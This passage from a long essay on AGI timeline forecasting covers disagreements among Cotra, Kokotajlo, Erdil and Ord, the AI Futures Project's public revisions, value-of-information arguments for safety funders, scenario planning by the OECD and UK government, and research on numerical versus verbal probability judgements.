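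Erdil disagreed with Cotra about the method. He gave a 50% chance that he would look back in thirty years and say that a model of this kind had captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure of that, he said, he would have more or less agreed with Cotra on the remote-jobs question. In the other 50%, he saw no clear route to AGI, so he defaulted to the long timescales that suit a technology nobody has a plan for. The 27-year gap between his median and Cotra's therefore depends heavily on how far to trust a model, which readers couldn't have worked out from the two medians alone.

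Habryka judged that the differences over commercial products and the chip supply explained some of the gap between Kokotajlo and Cotra, but not most of it. During the conversation, Kokotajlo admitted that he had been wrong to assume that at least one company would enthusiastically take the fastest route to AGI. All three agreed that they would shorten their timelines substantially if AI became much better at carrying skills from one task to another, for example by learning a new type of video game quickly after training on a different one.

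Kokotajlo and Erdil later found an event that would test their disagreement sooner. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. By his account in the comments under *AI Timelines*, he expected that AI would probably be able to do the engineering for most of them within four years, while Erdil thought it probably would not within fifteen. If AI could do it within four years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's position, and if not, Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's. Cotra reported in the same comments that her timelines had become much shorter, mainly because AI had improved almost twice as fast as she had expected at tasks that take a person a few hours.

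Ord has redrawn the three curves on one chart and thinks their overlap matters more than the gap between their medians. All three have the same lopsided shape, stretched to different lengths, and each forecaster gave real probability to years that the others favoured. He suggests that averaging them would be a reasonable approach. The overlap is only approximate, since the graphs were, as Habryka warned, very rough and especially unreliable at the early and late ends. Even so, the curves make clear that AGI arriving in the 2030s would not have refuted any of the three forecasts, which a reader could not tell from "four years" and "forty years" alone.

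### Updating in public

The AI Futures Project publishes its workings, as Cotra did, and also commits to revising them. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the model behind *AI 2027* and put the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. The group listed the reasons and planned to publish updates every quarter. The two men still give separate estimates, so readers can see that colleagues using the same model disagree.

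Revising in public has also led them to criticise their own method. They had dated the Automated Coder mainly by using measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, made by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that this approach had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what length of task would show that AI could replace a company's engineers, or whether any length would, and people who disagree about the shape of the trend can get vastly different dates from the same data. The group now prefers to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the group counts that as a gain of 0.5. It estimates how long the gain takes to double and extends the trend to the level it expects of an Automated Coder.

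The group wants its forecasts to be specific enough to be proven wrong. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis in detail is worthwhile even if it is unlikely. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) used the results as evidence about timing. They found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as the scenario described, and later raised that figure to about 75%.

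They also publish so that other people will act. In November 2026 everyone who wrote the group's latest update thought that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the industry urgently needed to pause or slow down, because they didn't think companies were on track to make such a system safe. Publishing the forecast lets readers see which date that advice depends on, even if they reject it.

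### Ord's wide curve

Ord publishes his curve, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of three to a hundred years, mainly to show how wide he thinks a reasonable curve should be. He argues that anyone with a narrow range has to believe that many intelligent, well-informed people who disagree see the evidence less clearly, when that should be true only about half the time. The disagreeing experts also have wide ranges. He wants governments and researchers to prepare for an early arrival without giving up projects that need a decade to produce results, and a single date would favour one of these aims over the other.

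Ord's argument is strongest for people who have no special evidence. Somebody with a good reason to trust one forecaster's model should give it more weight than an average would. A wide curve is also a substantive claim. Ord's gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, which many people would find alarming.

Ord defines his event loosely on purpose. A reader objected that people could argue for years about whether AI was yet able to take over the world. Ord replied that a measurable event, such as the replacement of 99% of remote jobs, makes forecasters argue about the hardest 1% of jobs, and that they would then need another forecast to connect the event to what matters. He has a point, and his curve is more useful for planning than the 2023 ones, but it is also harder to judge right or wrong. A publisher cannot always achieve both aims with one number.

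### How much a model adds

A model can make a guess look like a measurement. Cotra's six guesses span seventeen powers of ten, yet four of them led to dates within twenty years of 2050, close to the forecasts from Metaculus users and a survey of AI experts. Alexander suggested that good methods may converge on the truth or that, as Yudkowsky suspected, people may adjust their inputs until the answer looks sensible.

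Alexander illustrated the danger with an imaginary Victorian scientist who knows that the Moon travels through space and predicts that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. By extrapolating the growth in ship size between 1843 and 1858, with a little rounding, the scientist gets 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. Readers can check each step of the arithmetic, but the forecast is still worthless because size isn't what gets a ship into space. Alexander didn't think Cotra's mistake, if she had made one, was that bad. He was persuaded that computing power drives AI progress fairly reliably, but the report changed his own view only slightly.

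A commenter on Karnofsky's reply similarly complained that the report made a lot of assumptions to reach a conclusion weaker than the assumptions themselves. That is often true of forecasting models. It is less damaging if readers use the models to organise a disagreement, but it is a serious problem if they quote the median and forget the rest. Alexander doubted that anyone keeps a whole probability distribution in mind while reasoning, and said that he didn't.

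The AI Futures Project recently tested its model against new estimates from METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped progress up 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their published curves had put the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 below 4%. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would not surprise it, but Lifland and colleagues still concluded that their model had been wrong. They listed possible causes, admitted that they could not settle on one, and asked readers for corrections.

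Their new forecast used several methods, with central dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date came from their old model, after they discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. This approach keeps the model's structure and relies on the few runs that happened to fit, even though the surprising estimate was a reason to doubt that structure. The simpler methods avoid this problem by extending recent trends. The agreement of several methods on 2027 is somewhat reassuring, but less so because they share much of the same recent evidence.

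Precise numbers can also make a person's opinion look more settled than it is. Commenting under the LessWrong copy of the AI Futures Project's April update, one forecaster placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected himself after looking at his own numbers more carefully. He remarked that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Publishing gave him a reason to notice instability that was already there.

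### Dates from people with something to sell

Leaders of AI companies also name dates, and they have a financial reason to prefer early ones. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Investors are more willing to supply that money if they expect the result soon. A month later he was less confident about the early dates, calling 2026 or 2027 possible, but said it would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

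Even sincere forecasts from AI company leaders can be biased. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to start or join AI companies, so their average forecast would be early even if nobody exaggerated. Leaders also have reasons to avoid giving an early date, because it can invite regulation and embarrasses the speaker if it passes without AGI.

Some people without that incentive have reached similar dates. Kokotajlo gave a 2027 median in 2023, while he worked at OpenAI, and still gave 2027 after leaving, when he looked back on the events of 2024. This suggests that his forecast did not come from his employer, although he may have joined OpenAI partly because he already expected AGI soon. The best protection against a motivated date is to ask for a defined event, a probability and the reasoning behind it, all of which Cotra and the AI Futures Project provide.

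Independent forecasters still depend partly on the companies for data. One extrapolation in the November 2026 update extends the trend in a graph Anthropic published of how much of its own research and development AI had automated, which gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. Another uses self-reported estimates of how much AI speeds up work, which the update warns may be too optimistic.

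## Would a date, or a probability, change what anyone should do?

Some forecasters publish their timelines partly so that other people will act on them. Others who worry about AI reply that the date hardly matters, because the most urgent steps are much the same over a wide range of timelines. If they are right, much of the effort put into forecasting AGI would do more good elsewhere. Decision theory offers a way to test this claim, by working out how much a forecast is worth to someone making a choice.

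### What a forecast is worth

The value of information is the expected value of choosing after learning something, minus the expected value of choosing now. Information that could not change the choice therefore has zero value.

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two AI safety projects. If finished before AGI arrives, a ten-year project is worth 100 and a three-year project is worth 40. Otherwise, either is worth nothing. The funder is undecided between two views of the timeline. On the long view, there is an 85% chance that AGI is more than three years away and a 45% chance that it is more than ten years away. On the short view, the chances are 60% and 15%. A project's expected value is its value if finished in time multiplied by the chance of that happening.

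| | Long view | Short view | Equal credence in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year project | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Three-year project | 34 | 24 | 29 |

A funder who gives each view a 50% chance picks the ten-year project, which has an expected value of 30, against 29 for the three-year project. If the funder could learn which view was right before choosing, it would pick the ten-year project on the long view and the three-year project on the short one, for an average of 34.5. The information is therefore worth 4.5.

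Real research usually shifts an opinion without settling it. In this example, the ten-year project is the better choice unless the funder is more than 55% confident in the short view. A study that would move the funder from 50% to either 46% or 54% is worth nothing, because the funder would choose the ten-year project either way. A study that would move the funder to either 20% or 80% is worth 2.5.

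If the funder could also choose a project worth 50 on either view, they would pick it at once, and knowing which view is right would be worth nothing. People who say that timelines don't matter usually believe they have found a project like this. But the project has to be the best option on both views, not just a decent one. If it were worth only 32 on either view, an undecided funder would still choose it, but would switch to the ten-year project on learning that the long view was right. The information would then be worth 6.5, more than it was without the new project.

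Knowing the date would be worth much more than knowing which view is right. With only the two original projects, a funder who knew the year of AGI's arrival could always choose the most valuable project that would finish in time, and could expect 47, a gain of 17. No forecaster can provide that date. A probability distribution is worth less, but it may still be worth something.

### Acting without a date

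Soares and Yudkowsky consider the date of AGI hard to predict. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* they see a strong chance that nobody will know the date until it is too late for the world's governments to respond. They conclude that people must "act from a position of uncertainty, or we won't act at all". Ord, who publishes a probability curve, agrees that waiting is a mistake. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events have begun, when only crude responses will be left.

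This is a strong argument against waiting for a date, but it doesn't show that probabilities are useless. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as usual because the experts also consider it credible that it won't erupt. The mayor is wrong to do so, but would be much less wrong if the chance were one in ten thousand, even though the experts can't name the day of the eruption in either case.

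Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, made a stronger claim in 2025. She thinks it has been clear for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe is too high and too close, so people should be working on solutions. She wants to stop developing the most advanced models until it is safe to continue. She argues that this makes sense in a wide range of scenarios because it doesn't depend on exactly how capable AI has become. In her view, a plan that changes with every small revision to a forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing. She still accepts that a good estimate can inform a person's own work and help with outreach.

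Elmore also says that timelines lead people to make bad decisions. She has seen people abandon projects that might not reach their peak until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster that turns out to be worse. They treat the median date as a deadline, although by definition half the probability falls after it. They also ignore whatever a project achieves along the way. If the ten-year project in the example above produced 10 points a year, AGI at the end of the seventh year would leave the funder with 70 points instead of none. This is a good objection to planning around a median, but planning around the whole distribution would avoid the mistake.

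A pause is robust only for someone who already thinks dangerous AI has a substantial chance of arriving fairly soon. It would delay whatever good more advanced models might do, and someone who put the chance of dangerous AI within twenty years at 1% could reasonably reject it for that reason. One commenter told Elmore that most people, including most of those who might make the most important decisions, do not share her view of how close such AI is. A probability could change what those people decide, even if it can no longer change her decision.

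Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, made a more general version of the argument in *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated* (2022). He granted that AGI in one year would call for different actions than AGI in a hundred. But he thought that within a more reasonable range, most of the necessary work stays the same: assessing the risks of new systems, improving cooperation between the companies that build them, starting serious regulation, and getting competent people into companies and governments.

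His best evidence came from his own work. He and his colleagues had been highly confident that AI would get much better at language and image generation between 2020 and 2022. They were right, but he says knowing this did not help them prepare very much. They still had to analyse each system when it appeared, and some of the risks were impossible to foresee. In about a decade of AI policy work, he had seen few cases where more confidence about timelines would have made much difference. This is one person's recollection, and he calls it the most hand-wavy of his reasons. He is also a policy adviser, whose job is much the same from year to year. Somebody choosing between a three-year and a ten-year project might remember things differently.

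Brundage said that realistic examples of timelines leading to different policies would change his mind, and readers offered some. One reader pointed to interventions that would use up nearly all the money the effective altruism movement could spend, such as funding a preferred AI company at the frontier. If the benefit depends on AGI arriving within ten years, doubling the probability of that doubles the intervention's value. Brundage replied that such a project might make sense on longer timelines too, but conceded that he would mention it as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the essay. Another example was a technology that takes thirty years to have its effect. It loses more than half its value for people whose median date for AGI is twenty years away, because they think AGI will probably arrive first.

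An advocate of research on enhancing human intelligence reports on LessWrong that several funders have turned the work down because AGI would come too soon for it to matter. If AGI has a 90% chance of arriving within twenty years, a project that needs twenty years has a 10% chance of finishing in time. If the chance of AGI is 40%, the project has a 60% chance and is worth six times as much. The advocate suspects that the funders had no consistent probabilities in mind. If so, they rejected projects because of a timeline they hadn't stated clearly enough for an applicant to dispute.

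### Long projects and short timelines

Ord's planning argument depends on the size of the numbers. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it, and wait for people to read it. He thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time. A book that comes out too late may be worthless, but the project still keeps about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had. He hesitated over an earlier book, *The Precipice*, because he feared that AGI was too close, and he is now glad he wrote it.

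A 20% discount can change a decision only when the options are close in value. Even if the second-best option pays off soon enough to escape the discount, the book remains the better choice if it was originally at least 1.25 times as valuable. Ord guesses that people should stick with a best option that takes five to ten years to pay off, such as starting a research field, founding an organisation or finishing a doctorate, about half the time. His reason is that a person's best option is often several times better than the next. He co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have now joined and pledged part of their income to charity.

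Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied under Ord's essay that most people should focus on short timelines anyway. He puts the chance of full automation of AI research and development at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. If that is the relevant deadline, a book that takes five years to write keeps only half its expected value, so it has to be twice as good as the quicker alternative. Ord and Greenblatt would therefore give different advice to a writer whose book was one and a half times as valuable as the writer's next best option, mainly because they disagree about how likely the deadline is to fall within five years.

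Greenblatt's main argument, though, is about leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if AGI arrives at a particular time. He thinks work aimed at an early arrival does more good because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, the risk is higher, and planning is easier when the world still resembles the present one. He adds that such work usually remains useful if AGI comes later, while work designed for a late arrival is less useful if AGI comes early.

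Suppose some work is useful only if AGI arrives within five years, and other work only if it arrives later. Comparing them means multiplying the leverage of each by the probability that it will be useful. On Ord's one-in-five estimate, the early-arrival work needs more than four times the leverage to be the better choice. At 50%, it needs only slightly more leverage than the other work. If, as Greenblatt claims, short-timeline work is also useful on longer timelines, it needs less leverage than this, so he can favour it without being certain that AGI is near.

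*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, questions whether leverage is higher on short timelines. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and separates two ways of doing good. One is to make an AI takeover less likely. The value of this is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The other is to improve the future that follows if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. The value of that improvement has to be multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

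People who argue for focusing on short timelines often consider only how much they can reduce the risk of AI takeover. Forethought estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% better if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. So someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline should focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points on that timeline. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately can probably do this. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, and their leverage looks higher on medium timelines. Work on making a future without a takeover better has the most leverage if AGI is more than ten years away.

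Forethought calls this a rough research note and has limited confidence in its conclusions. The figures depend on political judgements at least as uncertain as the timelines. For example, Forethought rates a future that begins in 2045 below one that begins in 2035, largely because it expects China and other authoritarian states to have more influence by then. The note is more persuasive about which decisions depend on the date. Outreach to school pupils and support for early-career politicians are worth more if AGI is distant, while detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are worth more if it is close.

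Elmore and Ord are therefore partly talking about different people. A campaigner who wants a pause now would do much the same on either timeline, but a student deciding whether to spend five years on a doctorate would not.

### How fast to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to calculate what a timeline changes. It models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for making AGI go well. Each year the funder can spend on research, spend on influence over the people who build AGI, or save and earn interest. The advantage of spending slowly is that doubling one year's budget produces much less than double the results, but AGI may arrive before the money is spent.

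Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and better preparation raises the probability that AGI goes well. That probability follows an S-shaped curve, on which early spending achieves little, further spending achieves a lot, and still more achieves little again. The user enters a timeline as a probability for each year. If p(t) is the chance of AGI arriving in year t and Q(t) is the chance of it going well if it does, the funder wants the spending schedule that gives the largest value of

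∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−dt) dt

where d is a discount rate that the authors set at 2% a year, mostly to allow for other catastrophes that could make the work irrelevant. A computer searches for the best schedule. The table gives the average share of the funder's money to spend each year from 2022 to 2030, for different median dates and for different assumptions about how hard it is to make AGI go well.

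| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 25% | about 30% | about 35% |
| 2040 | about 18% | about 12% | about 8% |
| 2050 | about 15% | about 10% | 5–6.5% |

The best spending rate for a median AGI forecast of 2030 is between about 1.7 and 7 times the best rate for a median of 2050. A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is close, but a reason to save if it is distant.

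Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. Every figure in the table is higher than that. A funder in 2022 could therefore have concluded that spending should rise without choosing one of these timelines, though the timeline mattered for how much it should rise.

Later that year, Cook (2022) used the model to calculate the value of information directly in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*. He compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, to the combined forecast on Metaculus, which then had a median of 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the later median would improve the outcome by 40% by learning that the earlier one was right and changing the spending schedule to match. A funder who corrected the opposite mistake would gain 20%. These are relative gains in the discounted probability that AGI goes well, so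 a 40% gain could mean an increase from 0.20 to 0.28.

Changes of less than ten percentage points in the funder's confidence were worth little or nothing. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in either view was also worth very little, because an undecided funder's schedule already hedges between the two. The two-project example shows the same pattern, which supports Elmore's complaint about people who react to every update. The results also show that a large, well-founded revision can be valuable, particularly for someone who was overconfident.

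Cook is less clear about which error is worse. In his summary, people who wrongly believed in the later date gain more from being corrected, but in his analysis, correction is most valuable for people who are very confident in short timelines and wrong. The second result seems to come from cases where making AGI go well is hard. Cook says he is less confident in these results than in the earlier ones about spending.

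The earlier results are also not very secure. The model has about forty inputs that the user can set, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The inputs include an estimate that effective altruist donors had $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the month after the paper came out. According to the paper, a funder with much less money should save more at first, so the loss probably changed the best schedule even if the timeline stayed the same.

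The model also assumes that spending cannot change when AGI arrives, which rules out the delay that a campaign for a pause aims for. It leaves out most research that other people pay for, which the authors consider its biggest weakness. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a separate model that divides time into decades and also assigns some value to money left over after AGI. Both models imply that shorter timelines call for faster spending, but their exact percentages deserve little trust.

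Cook and Corlouer also tested what would happen if the funder learned the exact date of AGI shortly before it arrived. They call this a fire alarm, the term Yudkowsky used for a signal he did not expect to come. An alarm that let the funder spend 10% of the money in the last six months improved the outcome by 36%, and one that let them spend 20% over the last year improved it by 56%. In their model, learning the exact date late therefore helped about as much as correcting a serious error about the timeline years earlier. If Yudkowsky is right that no such signal will come, funders will have to rely on today's rougher estimates.

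### Keeping an estimate and publishing it

A funder can use an estimate without publishing it. In the two-project example, the 4.5 points come from making a better choice, so the funder gets them either way. Showing that forecasts improve decisions is therefore not enough to justify publishing them.

Publishing the forecast lets other people use it too. If ten funders with separate projects faced the same choice, the information would be worth 45 points in total, for little more than the original effort. The gain shrinks if they all rush into the same kind of work, because Greenblatt's case for short timelines rests partly on how few people are doing that work now.

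Publishing can also persuade people, which Brundage considered a separate purpose from informing decisions. He thought early surveys of AI researchers had been useful because they showed that AGI within the century was reasonable to discuss. By 2022, he argued, anyone open to persuasion already had plenty of evidence, including surveys, the work of leading researchers and official reports that took AGI seriously. He thought slightly better forecasts would not persuade the rest.

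The commenter who disagreed with Elmore thought that timeline models had brought AGI to the attention of people in government who would otherwise have focused on other problems. The commenter added that some models give later dates than those heard at AI companies and San Francisco Bay Area parties, so publishing them can also calm people down. Elmore answered that timelines make people panic and encourage them to argue about the forecast instead of facing the evidence. Neither measured how timelines affect an audience.

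Some drawbacks of publishing a timeline do not apply to a private estimate. Brundage recalled that around 2017 many people in effective altruism avoided talking publicly about short timelines because they feared encouraging a race to build AGI. He also worried that the movement would look foolish if it spent too much effort on speculation, though he called this his weakest reason. Ord's concern about what happens when a named year passes also applies only to published estimates.

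The most useful probability to publish may also differ from the one the forecaster should act on. Greenblatt says he usually states probabilities close to his own independent judgement, without fully adjusting them towards other experts' views. If forecasters all averaged in one another's numbers before publishing, readers would see agreement and might count the same evidence several times. When he does take account of other experts, his distribution becomes somewhat wider and its median later. He says the difference is small, but anyone who plans around a published number should know whether it includes that adjustment.

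### Planning without a date

Several planning methods try to do without a date. In 2022 Karnofsky proposed "nearcasting", which means asking what people should do if transformative AI arrived in a world much like today's. He had found it hard to say which actions would help when AI might be decades away, because an action that helps in one future can do harm in another. Assuming specific circumstances makes the question easier to answer.

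Karnofsky's main example is an imaginary company called Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they could build transformative AI within about a year. They expect to train it by rewarding behaviour that people approve of on many kinds of tasks. For the sake of safety, they can wait 6 to 24 months longer than necessary without a competitor releasing an equally powerful but less safe system. These details let Karnofsky ask which safety measures the company should take and what would help it prepare. He suggested repeating the exercise as the world changes, so that planners could see whether their conclusions change too.

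Nearcasting doesn't require a forecast of the year, but it does plan for an early arrival. Karnofsky defended this partly by arguing that advance planning would help most if AI arrives early, which is close to Greenblatt's argument about leverage. He also admitted that reality would probably differ from his example, in which transformative AI is a year away and the world has changed little, because he expected a slower transition. Ord's argument gives another reason for caution, which is that the leading companies, governments and supply of chips may be different by 2035, so a plan tailored to the present could fail. Someone who has a nearcast still has to decide how much effort to devote to it, and that requires at least a rough probability that AI will arrive soon.

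Governments more often use several scenarios at once. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent rapid pace, or accelerates until AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks. The paper, which drew on discussions with the writers of the International AI Safety Report, gives none of them a probability because Hobbs and colleagues consider the future of AI too uncertain. They say that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four, and that the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress.

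The UK's Government Office for Science takes the same approach. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the UK government's 2025 *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which presented five scenarios for finding policies that hold up under a range of conditions. The new report has five new scenarios, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Officials are meant to imagine a policy in each of these futures and change it where it fails. The office does not estimate how likely the scenarios are. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, which it says cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities.

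This method suits a policy that can work in every scenario. A government that trains its own experts to evaluate AI systems will probably benefit from them whether progress slows or accelerates. But some choices, like the funder's, have to favour one future over another. An official who won't assign probabilities to the scenarios could still pick the option with the best worst case. In the example, that is the three-year project, which is worth 24 in its worst case, against 15 for the ten-year project. This rule ignores how likely the worst case is, so it gives the same answer whether the short view has a 90% or a 1% chance of being right.

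Scenario planners also make judgements about probability when they decide what to include. For its original set, GO-Science combined five uncertain factors, each with two extreme outcomes, to get 32 combinations. The team removed those that seemed implausible or inconsistent, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative among the remaining 13. The OECD paper uses evidence up to October 2025 and includes a scenario in which AI stays at roughly that level until 2030. Progress doesn't stop in any of the new British scenarios, published in June 2026, and GO-Science predicts that AI capabilities will continue to increase. By then, the longest software tasks that AI could complete about half the time had grown from roughly 4 minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The two documents therefore give officials different ideas of what is plausible,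 and neither includes probabilities that would show how large the disagreement is.

The "Take-Off" scenario is close to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, for which Kokotajlo's median in early 2026 was 2030. An official who reads only the British document learns that the scenario is worth testing policies against, but not that a prominent forecaster considers it as likely as not by 2030. That probability could matter to a department deciding whether to spend 2% or 20% of its preparation budget on the scenario.

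Other planning documents do include dates or probabilities. A RAND (2025) report with the Centre for Future Generations, on whether Europe is prepared for AGI, gives a plausible window of 2030 to 2040, or possibly earlier, and stresses that substantial uncertainty remains. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* looks only three years ahead, gives probabilities with its projections, and invites readers to comment on them. A reader who thinks one of those probabilities is too low can say so and adjust a plan. The OECD and British scenarios leave each department to supply its own probabilities, so two departments could prepare for quite different futures without noticing that they disagree.

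## Does stating a number make a forecaster's judgement better or worse?

A department or funder gains nothing from writing down its own probability of AGI if doing so makes its judgement worse. Yudkowsky feared that stating a probability would worsen at least his own judgement. Nobody has tested this on AGI forecasts, and nobody can score an unstated intuition. Psychologists have instead compared judgements expressed in numbers with those expressed in words, and people who explain their judgements with people who don't.

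### Percentages against words

Intelligence agencies have long preferred phrases such as "likely" to percentages, partly for fear that using numbers misleads the analysts themselves. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested that fear on 208 national security officials, most of them military officers, and 1,561 people recruited online. Each person judged how likely 35 statements were to be true. Thirty had factual answers, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five concerned the future, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would be dead or out of Syria within six months. The researchers randomly assigned participants to answer in percentages or to pick from seven phrases running from "remote" to "almost certain".

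The people who gave percentages did worse than those who used phrases because they were too certain. The average squared gap between their probabilities and the truth was 14% higher among the officials and 11% higher online. The officials' percentages were 26 points away from 50% on average, compared with 19 points for the phrases, and the difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this.

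This is the best experimental support for Yudkowsky's claim, but it applies mainly to weak forecasters. Without the worst quarter of the officials, the gap fell to 5%, and the better halves of the groups did not reliably differ. Friedman and colleagues suspect that many of the poor performers weren't trying very hard, and that training or more effort would remove much of the problem.

The design also helped the phrases. The top phrase covered 86% to 100%, so someone who wanted to leave a little room for doubt might pick "very likely", which meant 72% to 85%, while someone writing a number might start at 100% and come down only to 95%. The phrases may therefore have made people less certain, or merely recorded them as less certain than they felt. When the researchers scored the phrases by what people usually mean by them, the gap shrank to 6% for the officials and 4% online. They also scored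 every percentage as if it were the average answer in its category, so forecasters got no credit for the finer detail in a number.

### What rounding throws away

The detail in a numerical forecast has some value. Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured it in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 members of the Good Judgment Project. The project was the winning team in a series of forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

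All the forecasters had given percentages. The researchers rounded these to match the vaguer language that officials use, then calculated how much the error grew. A phrase such as "we assess" means only that something is more likely than not, so it divides the scale into two categories. Low, moderate and high confidence divide it into three, and a list of standard phrases divides it into seven.

| Average increase in error | Two categories | Three categories | Seven categories |
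|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 31% | 12% | 2% |
| Untrained, working alone | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Trained, working in groups | 49% | 18% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 562% | 236% | 40% |

The superforecasters' losses look very large because their original errors were very small. Someone who gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to 25%, the midpoint of the lower of two categories, raises the error to 0.0625. A few questions also pull up the average loss. The median loss for superforecasters with two categories was 142%.

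Vague language therefore loses the most information when the speaker is knowledgeable. The average superforecaster could usefully divide the probability scale into about eleven categories. The people who gained from finer numbers tended to be more accurate, to have answered more questions, and to have had training or worked in a team. Education and numeracy made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for accuracy, so being bad at mathematics is not much of a reason to decline to give a number.

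Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that false precision can be a real concern, but that using too few categories discards the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters. Friedman added that numbers help especially with very rare events. On the seven-phrase scale, a 1% and a 10% chance of AGI arriving next year are both "remote", though they could justify very different precautions.

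Rounding forecasts measures how much information the numbers contain, but it can't show whether stating a number improved anyone's thinking, since no group in the tournament forecast in words. Rounding also slightly improved the typical accuracy of ordinary forecasters' most extreme estimates, which fits the excessive certainty in the 2017 experiment. An untrained person probably loses little by choosing among seven phrases instead of stating a number, and may gain by avoiding the extremes. A skilled forecaster loses much more. Anyone who says only that AGI will "probably" come by 2040 leaves out most of the detail in their estimate.

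### Training and practice

Overconfidence is common but fairly easy to reduce. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 estimates by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, and especially prone to believe things that turned out to be false. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

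The Good Judgment Project gave randomly chosen members up to an hour of training in probability. In each of the four tournaments, the trained forecasters scored 6% to 12% better than the untrained ones. In the last tournament, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principles from the training they had used. The principle most clearly associated with accuracy was finding a comparison class, which means looking up how often similar things have happened before.

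People who made more forecasts on each question generally did better, but having taken part in an earlier tournament did not by itself make anyone reliably more accurate. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) also lists deliberation time, open-mindedness and political knowledge among the predictors of accuracy, and reports that the best forecasters saw forecasting as a skill that takes deliberate practice. Some of this may reflect motivation, since the project could assign people to training but could not control how willing they were to work at it.

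Scott Alexander notes in his Slate Star Codex review of *Superforecasting* that the skilled forecasters tend to say they don't explicitly use numbers while working out a forecast, though many have a mathematical background. They can reach a judgement in some other way and record it as a percentage at the end. Yudkowsky could do the same with his sense of AGI's timing. He might still worry that the number would distort his later thinking, and none of these studies tests that directly. The tournament's results are mildly reassuring, because people who committed to a number and then kept revising it were among the most accurate.

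### Explaining an intuition

Yudkowsky's worry resembles a well-known finding about taste. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students rate brands of strawberry jam and compared the ratings with those of experts. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who just gave a rating. In another study, 243 students chose college courses. Those who analysed their reasons or evaluated every feature of every course made choices further from expert opinion than those who did neither.

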